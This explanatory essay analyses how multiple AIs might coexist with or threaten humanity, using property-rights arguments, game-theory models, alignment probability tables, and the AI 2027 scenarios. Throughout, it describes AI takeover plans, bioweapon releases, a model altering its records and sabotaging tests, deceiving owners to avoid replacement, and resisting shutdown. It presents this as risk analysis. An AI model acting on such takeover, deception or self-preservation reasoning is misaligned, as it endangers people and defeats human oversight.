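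Assadi explains why even misaligned AIs might do this. His example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, which leaves less for anyone to buy, including the thieves. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output in Russia fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks seized most of the land and factories. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures weren't the only cause.

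Assadi therefore proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose. An AI that only wanted paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own everything, but a revolution would be risky, and no AI could carry one out alone. People wouldn't have to be useful, because they could live on the income from their land and shares.

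Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs can respect each other's property without respecting ours. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't decide he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Similarly, an AI that took our land might keep its good reputation among other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. We can be fairly sure that the humans there would take over, even though we can't predict when or how.

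In the interview, Filan similarly objected that AIs could draw the line between those who do useful work and those who don't, and then any AI that still worked would be safe. Assadi answered that such an AI wouldn't be safe for long. The least capable AIs will some day be obsolete and have to live on their savings, just as people do. If they have helped to take everything from people who don't work, they can expect better AIs to do the same to them. Even the best AIs, which have nothing to fear, might hold back because the weaker ones could go on strike.

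Filan suggested that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first. He also thought that small, cheap AIs might always be the best choice for simple work, in which case the winners would end up rebuilding the kind of AIs they had killed.

An obsolete AI would have less to fear if AIs respected each other's property but not humans'. Assadi doubts that AIs would make this distinction, because people and AIs would already be working together in mixed organizations. He also rejects comparisons with animals. He argues that we don't trade with ants because they can't understand an offer, whereas people can, and people of very different sophistication often trade with each other. A man who sells ice cream on the beach doesn't understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his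 property. However, the seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon can't overrule, and people might have no such protection once AIs ran the police and courts.

Societies have often kept property secure for some people and not for others. Free citizens of the United States had fairly secure property for generations while millions of others were slaves. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention two cases in which the authorities turned on one group of owners. Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his debts to them came due, and English property law survived. In Portugal, the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreigners who had lent these merchants money couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. This suggests that robbing one group is more costly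 when its members owe money to others. People might be safer if AIs lent to them and held shares in their companies, because those AIs would lose money if others took people's property.

The temptation to seize human property also depends on how much people own. AIs as a group gain only if the seizure destroys a smaller share of the world's wealth than people hold. If people owned half of that wealth, AIs would gain even if they destroyed a third of the total. But they would lose from a seizure that destroyed 2 percent if people owned only 1 percent. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the property anyway, which by this reasoning would make people safer. A few AIs could still profit, though, by taking what they wanted and leaving the others to bear most of the damage.

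Filan worried that if one AI started taking human property, others might follow because they would have less reason to hold back. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of starting. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred AIs starts is about 39 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the other AIs might stop the thief to protect the system.

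Assadi argues from history that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. He thinks the worst case was Tasmania, where British settlers killed many of the inhabitants in the nineteenth century and sent the few who remained to a penal colony. The Tasmanians were far behind the British in technology, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. AIs that joined the economy gradually would start out in the same legal system as people. His argument is therefore strongest if there are many AIs with different abilities and none improves so quickly that it no longer needs the others. He puts the chance of such rapid improvement at 5 to 10 percent.

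He also gave Filan a rough estimate of 5 to 10 percent for the overall risk of something like extinction or human slavery if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of that risk comes from the possibility of one AI quickly becoming dominant, which property rights wouldn't prevent.

Secure property rights protect people against theft, but not necessarily against extinction as a side effect of what AIs do. An AI could honor every human's claim to land and still heat the air above it until nothing grew. People would also need laws against such damage, and AIs willing to enforce them. An AI that didn't need a cool planet would have little reason to want those laws.

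### What people could offer in trade

Salib and Goldstein also want to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, but their argument depends on people having something to sell. They start with a game in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack. An attack is an attempt to destroy or permanently disempower the other side, so shutting down a misaligned AI counts as one. Each number is what an outcome is worth to one side.

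| | Humans attack | Humans don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs don't attack** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. They can't escape it by signing a peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce the treaty.

Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one where people provide computing power and an AI designs a vaccine. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring. If both sides expect to trade for that long, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking (1,000 instead of 0),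 so war remains possible even though both would prefer peace.

The more valuable trade is, the less an AI needs to trust humans to choose peace. Suppose an AI thinks there is a probability p that humans will stay peaceful, and that a lifetime of trade is worth T. Trading is worth pT, while attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). If T is 5,001, the AI should trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that humans will stay peaceful. If T is 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 percent sure.

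Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, so an exchange in the distant future counts for as much as one today. If each exchange had a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, the expected value of trading would fall to 5,000, and the AI would have no reason to prefer it to a successful attack. The argument also depends on the sides not knowing in advance which exchange will be the last, because each would then want to attack just before it. An AI that could predict when human work would stop being worth buying might therefore attack while people were still useful.

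Human work could stay useful even if AIs were better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she would lose $500 in earnings. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes. But if energy were scarce instead of chips, people would be using what the AI needed most, so it would do the work itself, seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

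Even if people always have something to sell, it might not pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull plows after tractors arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed, and farmers bred far fewer of them. When a reader of a forum post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, the reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. People who owned land could live on the rent instead, but that relies on Assadi's argument for why AIs would keep paying it.

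The model treats all AIs as a single player, so it doesn't show that several are safer than one. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, because the first human-level AI could have millions of copies with the same goals and discourage investment in others. Their argument applies to a single misaligned AI if it isn't yet strong enough to defeat people safely. More AIs could make people safer, because an AI that attacked people would destroy the other AIs' trading partners, and the others might try to stop it. But AIs could also trade with each other, which would make people less valuable to them. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs the right to copy themselves freely, partly because a large group of cooperating copies might no longer have a reason to stay at peace with people.

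### What competition would do to the AIs

Competition could also make several AIs more dangerous than one. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so they might end up in a race in which any AI that spared land for people or slowed its growth would risk defeat by the others. If each AI's industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month to build shelters for people would end up about 6 percent smaller than its equals, and might lose the next fight over territory. A single dominant AI would lose almost nothing by pausing for a month. An AI that cared slightly about people might therefore spare them if it were alone, but let them die if it had rivals. The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to pause, so the danger is greatest if they can't enforce agreements and small differences in strength decide which of them survive.

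A related worry is that such a race would strip AIs of any values they started with, leaving only the drive to expand. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputed this in a talk in December 2025. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight, but no single species has replaced all the others, because when one becomes common, others gain by specializing against it. Millidge thinks human values also came from competition. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favored friendship and kindness, as well as the anger that makes us punish cheats. AIs that had to live with each other might come to value similar things.

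Millidge expects this only if the AIs have roughly equal power, can gain from cooperating, and remember how others have treated them. They would also have to be limited enough to need simple rules such as "don't steal", because an AI that could work out exactly when stealing would benefit it might not need the rule. AIs might not meet these conditions. If they could read each other's minds or merge, they would have less need for values that protect against cheating. If one wanted only paperclips and another only staplers, they would have less to trade than people with many different wants.

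Even if AIs became kind to each other, their kindness might not extend to us. The pressures that Millidge describes would work between AIs of similar strength, while people would be far weaker and might have nothing to offer. Humans evolved to cooperate with each other, but we still wiped out the dodo and keep billions of animals in factory farms. We also love dogs, so kindness can extend to weaker creatures, but we can't count on AIs treating us the way we treat dogs. Millidge points out that an AI stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together, and so need allies. People would benefit only if they were powerful enough to be useful allies. The diversity of plankton also gives us little reason to expect that humans would survive, since an ocean can remain full of different species after any particular one has died out.

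### Whether competition is better in every scenario

Wu (2022) makes a stronger claim in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that competing AIs are better for humanity than a single AI in every final scenario. The dissertation compares the two in a worst case where AIs don't care about people, a best case where they want to help, and an intermediate case.

In Wu's worst case, AIs enslave people while people are still useful and later stop caring whether they live. A single AI could then exterminate people whenever it liked. If there were several AIs, some might step in to prevent the extermination because they thought it would help their rivals more than themselves. People might also have time to recover while the AIs fought each other. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam.

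An AI would have this reason to protect us only if it expected to lose out to its rivals when we died. If we were in the way of all the AIs, they could agree to remove us and share the land. A protector would also have to notice an attack in time and be able to stop it. Wu assumes that no AI can destroy or control another, but an AI that couldn't defeat its rivals might still be able to defeat us. It could release a disease that killed everyone without harming any computers. We might also be less lucky than the fisherman, because a war between AIs could destroy our food supply even if neither side was attacking us.

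Side effects are harder for a protector to prevent, because one AI that expands without limit can ruin the planet for everyone. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 20 percent chance of wanting to protect people and a 20 percent chance of expanding without limit. There is an 89 percent chance that at least one wants to protect people, and the same chance that at least one expands without limit. Adding AIs makes both more likely, so whether people survive depends on whether the protective AIs or the expanding ones are stronger.

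In the best case, the AIs want to help humanity as a whole. Even then, Wu argues, an AI might misunderstand what people want and, for example, keep them happy with drugs. Other AIs could correct it, while nobody could correct a single dominant AI. This works only if the AIs don't all make the same mistake, which they might if they had learned from the same data. If the AIs instead helped rival governments, they could fight wars for them.

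In the intermediate case, some AIs side with people, so the risk depends on how powerful those AIs are. Wu admits that people could lose but thinks "it is better to have a choice than no choice". This is a reason to value having a say in our future, but having a say doesn't make us more likely to survive. If a single AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a struggle among several AIs had a 20 percent chance of doing so, we would be safer with the single AI.

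## Some AIs that serve humans and some that do not

Suppose every new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI dominates the world, there is a 10 percent chance that it will care about people. If many AIs share the world, about a tenth of them will care about people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this thought experiment to argue that humanity would probably be safer with many AIs, because the aligned tenth would advocate for people.

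They give two reasons why a minority of advocates might be enough. People could survive even if most AIs were misaligned, provided there was a "critical mass" of aligned ones. People could also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Luxembourg, for example, couldn't defend itself against a large country on its own, but it belongs to NATO.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also describe a danger that a single dominant AI wouldn't pose. Several AIs might fight long wars that none of them could win, and people could die as bystanders even if many of the AIs were on their side. They admit that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. They don't estimate how likely the wars are, and they call their preference for many AIs tentative.

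### How many aligned AIs are enough

A large population will almost certainly include some aligned AIs, but whether they can save humanity depends on the critical share. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If one aligned AI is enough to save humanity, ten AIs are much safer than a single AI. But if three are needed, the chance of survival is only 7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single AI.

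More generally, suppose there are n equally powerful AIs, each aligned with probability p, and people survive only if at least k of them are aligned. The chance of survival is then

P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j AIs out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly j are aligned. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three AIs out of ten. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that exactly three are aligned is 120 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or 5.7 percent. Adding the chance that four or more are aligned gives the 7 percent above.

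| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 5% | 93% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| One dominant AI instead of ten | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Having many AIs can be more dangerous than having one, even if nearly all of them are aligned. If each of ten AIs has a 90 percent chance of being aligned but one hostile AI is enough to kill everyone, all ten must be aligned for people to survive. The chance of that is 35 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single AI. If people could survive up to two hostile AIs, having ten would be slightly safer than having one, with a 93 percent chance of survival.

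Adding more AIs pushes the chance of human survival toward 0 or 100 percent. With a hundred AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of serving humans, people have a 98 percent chance of survival if the critical share is 5 percent, but only a 0.2 percent chance if it is 20 percent. In a very large population of AIs, people are nearly certain to survive if the critical share is well below 10 percent and nearly certain to die if it is well above.

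The AIs probably won't be equally powerful. Suppose one of the ten holds half of all power and the other nine share the rest equally. If the critical share is 30 percent, people survive if the strongest AI is aligned or if at least six of the weaker ones are. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the second possibility is so unlikely that the chance of survival is almost exactly 10 percent, the same as with a single AI.

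These figures assume that everyone dies if too few AIs are aligned. If misaligned AIs sometimes spare people, as Greenblatt expects, the chances of survival would all be higher. The figures also leave out war between the AIs. If one aligned AI in ten is enough, but fighting has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of survival falls from 65 percent to 10 percent in about 187 years. That is the same chance people would have with a single AI, assuming an aligned one made no fatal mistakes.

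### When the AIs fail together

The AIs' chances of being aligned may not be independent. If ten companies use the same training method, 10 percent might be the chance that the method works at all, in which case people would end up with either ten aligned AIs or none.

A simple way to include this common-cause failure is to suppose that with probability c, all the AIs turn out the same, and otherwise each turns out independently. The chance of survival is then cp + (1 − c)P, where P comes from the formula above.

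| Chance that all ten turn out the same | One needed, 10% each | Three needed, 10% each | All ten needed, 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 7% | 35% |
| 50% | 38% | 9% | 62% |
| 90% | 16% | 10% | 84% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The more alike ten AIs are, the closer the risk of human extinction is to what it would be with only one. Similarity therefore raises the risk if people need only one friendly AI to survive, but lowers it if a single hostile AI could kill everyone.

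Some evidence suggests that models from different companies make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

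Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. A grader tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This could be a problem for anyone using one company's AI to check another's, since the checker might miss a flaw that both share.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. But some correlation would appear even without a shared flaw, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much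 depends on how much agreement we would expect anyway, for instance because some questions are harder than others. Different assumptions about this can lead to very different conclusions.

Neither experiment measured the models' goals, and models that make the same errors may still have completely different goals. But Spiro suggests that the errors could come from overlapping training data, similar designs, and similar training on human feedback, and these could also give models similar goals. It would therefore be risky to treat the alignment of ten companies' AIs as ten independent events, although we can't determine the value of c from these studies.

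A shared flaw could also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems made of several AI agents, warns that when every agent makes the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. If nine AIs with the same blind spot all judged a tenth to be safe, their owners might be much more confident than they should be.

Companies could make shared flaws less likely by training their AIs in different ways. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a method that aligns one AI might not work on the others. Suppose ten identical AIs have a 10 percent chance of all being aligned, while ten very different ones each have an independent 5 percent chance. If people need only one aligned AI to survive, variety raises their chance of survival from 10 to 40 percent. If they need three, variety lowers that chance from 10 to about 1 percent.

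### What the critical share depends on

If a tenth of the AIs are aligned, they may have less than a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", in which the constraints needed to align AIs make them less capable. If each aligned AI is half as powerful as each of the others, the aligned AIs together hold only about 5 percent of all power.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, describes a similar case. A leading American company discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. It replaces Agent-4 with a version whose reasoning people can read, but the new model makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The company loses its lead over its Chinese rival and recovers partly because the government gives it most of the other American companies' computing power.

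People could reduce the critical share by siding with the aligned AIs, if they knew which ones those were. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US government tells two AIs to test each other. Elara-3, which is aligned, correctly concludes that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then Agent-4 has helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

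The critical share will be high if it is easier to make the Earth uninhabitable than to protect it. A model in *AI 2027* comes up with a plan to release a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere, and one release might be enough. Heat builds up more slowly, but it is also hard to defend against. Suppose misaligned AIs control a tenth of the world's industry, and the other nine-tenths gives off no heat. If industry doubles every year, the misaligned tenth will warm the planet by ten degrees only a little over three years later than all of industry would have. Aligned AIs have to stop the others from expanding or persuade them to expand elsewhere, because limiting the heat from their own factories only delays the warming.

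### Bargaining for the Earth

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a treaty between an American and a Chinese superintelligence. In the first, the American company keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. China's DeepCent-2 is also misaligned. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 encourage an arms race between their countries, then propose to end it by designing a new AI together, Consensus-1. They tell people that it will want both countries to flourish, but they build it to serve a compromise between their own goals.

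At first, people live in luxury and diseases disappear. But by early 2030, robot factories have filled their special zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, until it finds them too much of an obstacle. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then activates the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines, leaving no humans alive. The AI keeps brain scans of the victims.

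In the second ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds Safer-4, which is aligned with the committee of officials and executives who control it. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. It secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, admitting that it doesn't care about China and would gladly betray the country. Safer-4 and its American allies are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about the Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything there. The AIs again build a Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement, but this time people survive. The AIs later help to overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and the United States comes to dominate a new world government.

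People survive in the second ending because one of the two negotiating AIs wants them to and is strong enough to insist. The misaligned AI is no kinder than in the first ending, where the AIs keep the peace just as well but neither asks for anything on our behalf.

In the story, DeepCent-2 is also willing to give up the Earth for little in return, because it mainly wants power, computers and information, and space has far more material for computers. An AI in a hurry might demand more, because the factories and mines it needed to get started would already be on Earth. In the first ending, Consensus-1 covers the Earth with factories before spreading through the solar system.

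An aligned AI may have to concede a lot to other AIs because it cares about people. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Agent-4 and a Chinese AI called Deep-2 gain access to conventional and biological weapons. At one point, they estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. But they know that Elara-3, the aligned AI, wants to avoid deaths, so they demand more than their strength justifies. They end up with three-quarters of space, while people keep the Earth and the remaining quarter.

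Accepting such a deal can make sense for people. Suppose they value the Earth and a quarter of space at 95, the Earth and all of space at 100, and extinction at 0. A war they have a 90 percent chance of winning is worth 90, which is less than the deal even before counting the people who would die in a victory. The two misaligned AIs could expect only about a tenth of the universe from fighting, so they would also have accepted much less than three-quarters.

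Such bargains can fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their model that AIs don't bargain, because they couldn't trust each other's promises. Without bargaining, the aligned tenth in their thought experiment would have to protect people by force, which probably requires a larger share of power. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think trade might give AIs a reason to keep their agreements.

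In both scenarios, the AIs solve the problem by building an enforcer they all trust. This takes time, because the enforcer has to run on most of the world's AI chips. In the later scenario, making enough special chips takes most of a year. For the first few months, countries switch off about 90 percent of their AI computing power and search for hidden data centers and biological weapons. The scenario's author considers it just as plausible that the treaty would collapse during this period, leading to a world war.

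### Defending the world against a hostile AI

If bargaining fails, aligned AIs have to be able to stop an attack. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed this in a 2022 post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGIs are AIs with general abilities at least comparable to ours.) Even if most builders are careful, one careless builder could release an AI that the others have to contain.

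In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd recommends Byrnes's post for its discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk. A hostile AI wouldn't need to build weapons if it could trick a government into using its existing nuclear weapons. To prevent this, an aligned AI might have to protect the warning systems of every nuclear power, including countries that would never give a foreign AI access.

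Herd thinks only a halt to the spread of such AIs or a benevolent takeover is likely to work in the long run, and notes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that Byrnes had reached similar conclusions by a somewhat different route. If they are right, people can't rely for long on friendly and hostile AIs holding each other in check.

Defenders may also have to follow rules that attackers can ignore. The AI Futures Project's scenario lists two advantages of misaligned AIs. They can exploit any field in which causing harm is easier than preventing it, while developers train aligned AIs to avoid causing harm. They also don't have to ask anyone's permission. For example, the misaligned Agent-4 helps criminal gangs so that police forces will need its help to fight them. The aligned Elara-3 would never consider this, or would ask its owners first.

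Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic about defense. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit our buildings with sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps by then. He adds that still more advanced technology could give people tiny air filters inside their bodies and let them update their immune systems as soon as someone discovered a new disease.

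This is a good objection to stories in which attackers get very advanced technology and defenders get almost none. But it holds only if the second-strongest AI is aligned and people let it into their homes before the attack. Air filters also wouldn't protect crops from a new organism or keep the planet cool, so the objection is stronger for a pandemic than for the loss of a habitable Earth.

Defenders might get some practice against weaker misaligned AIs. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned AI might attack before it is strong enough to win. It might expect its developers to replace it soon and prefer a small chance of success to none. It might also overestimate its own strength, or want something that doesn't require taking over the world. Failed attacks would alert people to the danger and show them which defenses work. But each attempt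 would carry some risk of killing everyone, and these risks would add up.

### When the aligned AIs have rival owners

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment assumes that the aligned AIs share humanity's values. But AIs might instead serve governments that distrust each other. Suppose one AI serves the United States and another serves China, each with 35 percent of all power, while a third serves no human and holds the remaining 30 percent. If the critical share is 50 percent, the first two can protect people only by working together. The third AI can try to prevent this by offering each government help against the other. Coalitions can therefore make a weak party important even if that party is a misaligned AI.

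In the second ending of *AI 2027*, American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. The warning is true, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. They agree to run American tests in their own data centers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security there, but they can't convince the Chinese.

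In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Agent-4 tells dozens of governments that the United States shut it down because it refused to help America dominate the world. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. The United States offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections, but this would leave them dependent on American technology. These countries have good reason to fear Elara-3 because it serves the United States, which makes Agent-4's promise of independence more attractive. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also spread anti-American propaganda, because their best chance of taking over is to turn people against each other.

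An AI that serves one country might not bargain for anyone else. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government for a few percent more of the resources in space. If an American AI cared only about Americans, it could accept a treaty that let everyone else die. Like a single AI that serves one state, such a treaty would prevent extinction but not mass death.

Rival governments could cooperate to protect the Earth without settling all their disputes. The United States and China could disagree about Taiwan and still work together to deflect an asteroid, because the asteroid would threaten them both. They would have the same reason to stop an AI whose factories were overheating the planet. But they would first have to agree that the AI was dangerous, and the AI could tell each government that the other was lying.

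## How the number of builders changes which case arises

We have so far treated the number of AIs that share the world and the chance that each is aligned as separate assumptions. Both depend partly on how many projects are building advanced AI. Competing builders may take less care, which makes misaligned AIs more likely. If there are many builders, they may also finish closer together in time, which makes it harder for any one AI to defeat the rest.

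### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. There is only one winner however many teams take part, and the probability of disaster depends only on that team's safety level.

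A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, and each knows the other's. If both are completely safe, A wins with a score (capability minus safety) of −0.3 against B's −0.5, and there is no disaster. But if e is 1, B gets nothing from A's success, so it would rather cut its safety to 0.75 and win with a 25 percent risk of disaster. A then cuts its own safety to stay ahead, and the two keep cutting until A's safety is down to 0.2. A's score is now 0.5, which B can't beat even with no precautions. A still wins, but the chance of a disaster is 80 percent.

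With less enmity, B gives up sooner. Suppose e is 0.5 and A's safety is 0.4. If B lets A win, B's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To win, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make its expected payoff less than 0.2. B therefore stops competing, and the risk is 60 percent. In general, B stops once A's safety is no higher than A's lead divided by e. If e is only 0.2, A can be completely safe and B still won't compete.

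In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, a reader suggested adding a government regulator. If a regulator made both teams keep their safety at 0.5 or above in the example with the most enmity, A could raise its safety to 0.7 without B overtaking it, which would lower the risk from 80 to 30 percent. The reader also thought teams would need some safety just to make their AIs work in the real world. That should help with AIs that obviously malfunction, but an AI with the wrong goals might work well until it was strong enough to take power.

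Teams may know less about each other than A and B do. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 5, it gains a fifth of that difference. The table applies their formulas to two teams and to five.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 5, e = 0.5 |
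|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% with two, 80% with five | 0% with two, 60% with five | 0% with either |
| Only its own | 67% with two, 83% with five | 56% with two, 72% with five | 3% with two, 1% with five |
| Every team's | 67% with two, 83% with five | 42% with two, 67% with five | 10% with two, 22% with five |

More teams usually mean more risk, and so does more enmity between them. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk, which is lowest when teams don't know even their own. Adding teams reduces the risk only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in very specific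 situations.

A disaster in this model isn't necessarily extinction. If it means a takeover by a misaligned AI, and Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of such takeovers would kill everyone, then with μ and e both 1, going from two teams to five in the first row would raise the risk of extinction from about 13 to 20 percent. The model also treats the race as a single contest, so teams can't become more careful after a small accident. In later models by Stafford and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, builders also trade safety for speed.

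In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether it is in anyone's interest to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They describe the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

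The numbers only rank the outcomes, but treating them as amounts shows how danger changes the choice. Suppose any race has a probability r of ending in a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both countries. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − r), which is less than 3 if r is above 25 percent. At that level of risk, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because holding back would get it nothing.

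Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible, and they think countries can influence each other's choices through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Besides misaligned AI, their case against racing includes misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a gradual loss of control to AIs, and a series of disruptions that ends in collapse. They point out that someone who dismisses one of these dangers may still have reason to fear the others.

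### Selection after the race

Even if every builder starts with an aligned AI, competition could change what later AIs are like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will evolve because they meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from each other, new versions resemble old ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Natural selection doesn't require genes. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. When Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, Microsoft replaced it with a browser based on the same technology.

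In one of Hendrycks's examples, companies tell their AIs to plan marketing campaigns or design cars, and add constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company writes "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. Its AI may seldom break the law, but it has an advantage whenever doing so would be profitable and nobody would notice. Hendrycks also expects AIs that are hard to switch off, perhaps because a company's daily work depends on them, to outlast the others. Boards that give up oversight to keep pace with competitors would make it easier for such AIs to spread.

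A small advantage can be enough for AIs with weak constraints to gain much of the power. Suppose they start with 1 percent of it, and in each generation their power grows by 10 percent relative to that of the other AIs. After 48 generations they hold about half. This would take about half a century if a new generation appeared every year, but less than a year if one appeared every week. Hendrycks thinks AIs that redesign themselves could go through generations much faster than that.

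An AI that breaks the law for its owner may still be aligned with that owner, but one that deceives its owner to avoid being replaced is no longer trying to do what the owner wants. If deceptive AIs spread, a world of aligned AIs would become mixed, and the aligned share could fall below the critical share even though the builders originally solved the alignment problem.

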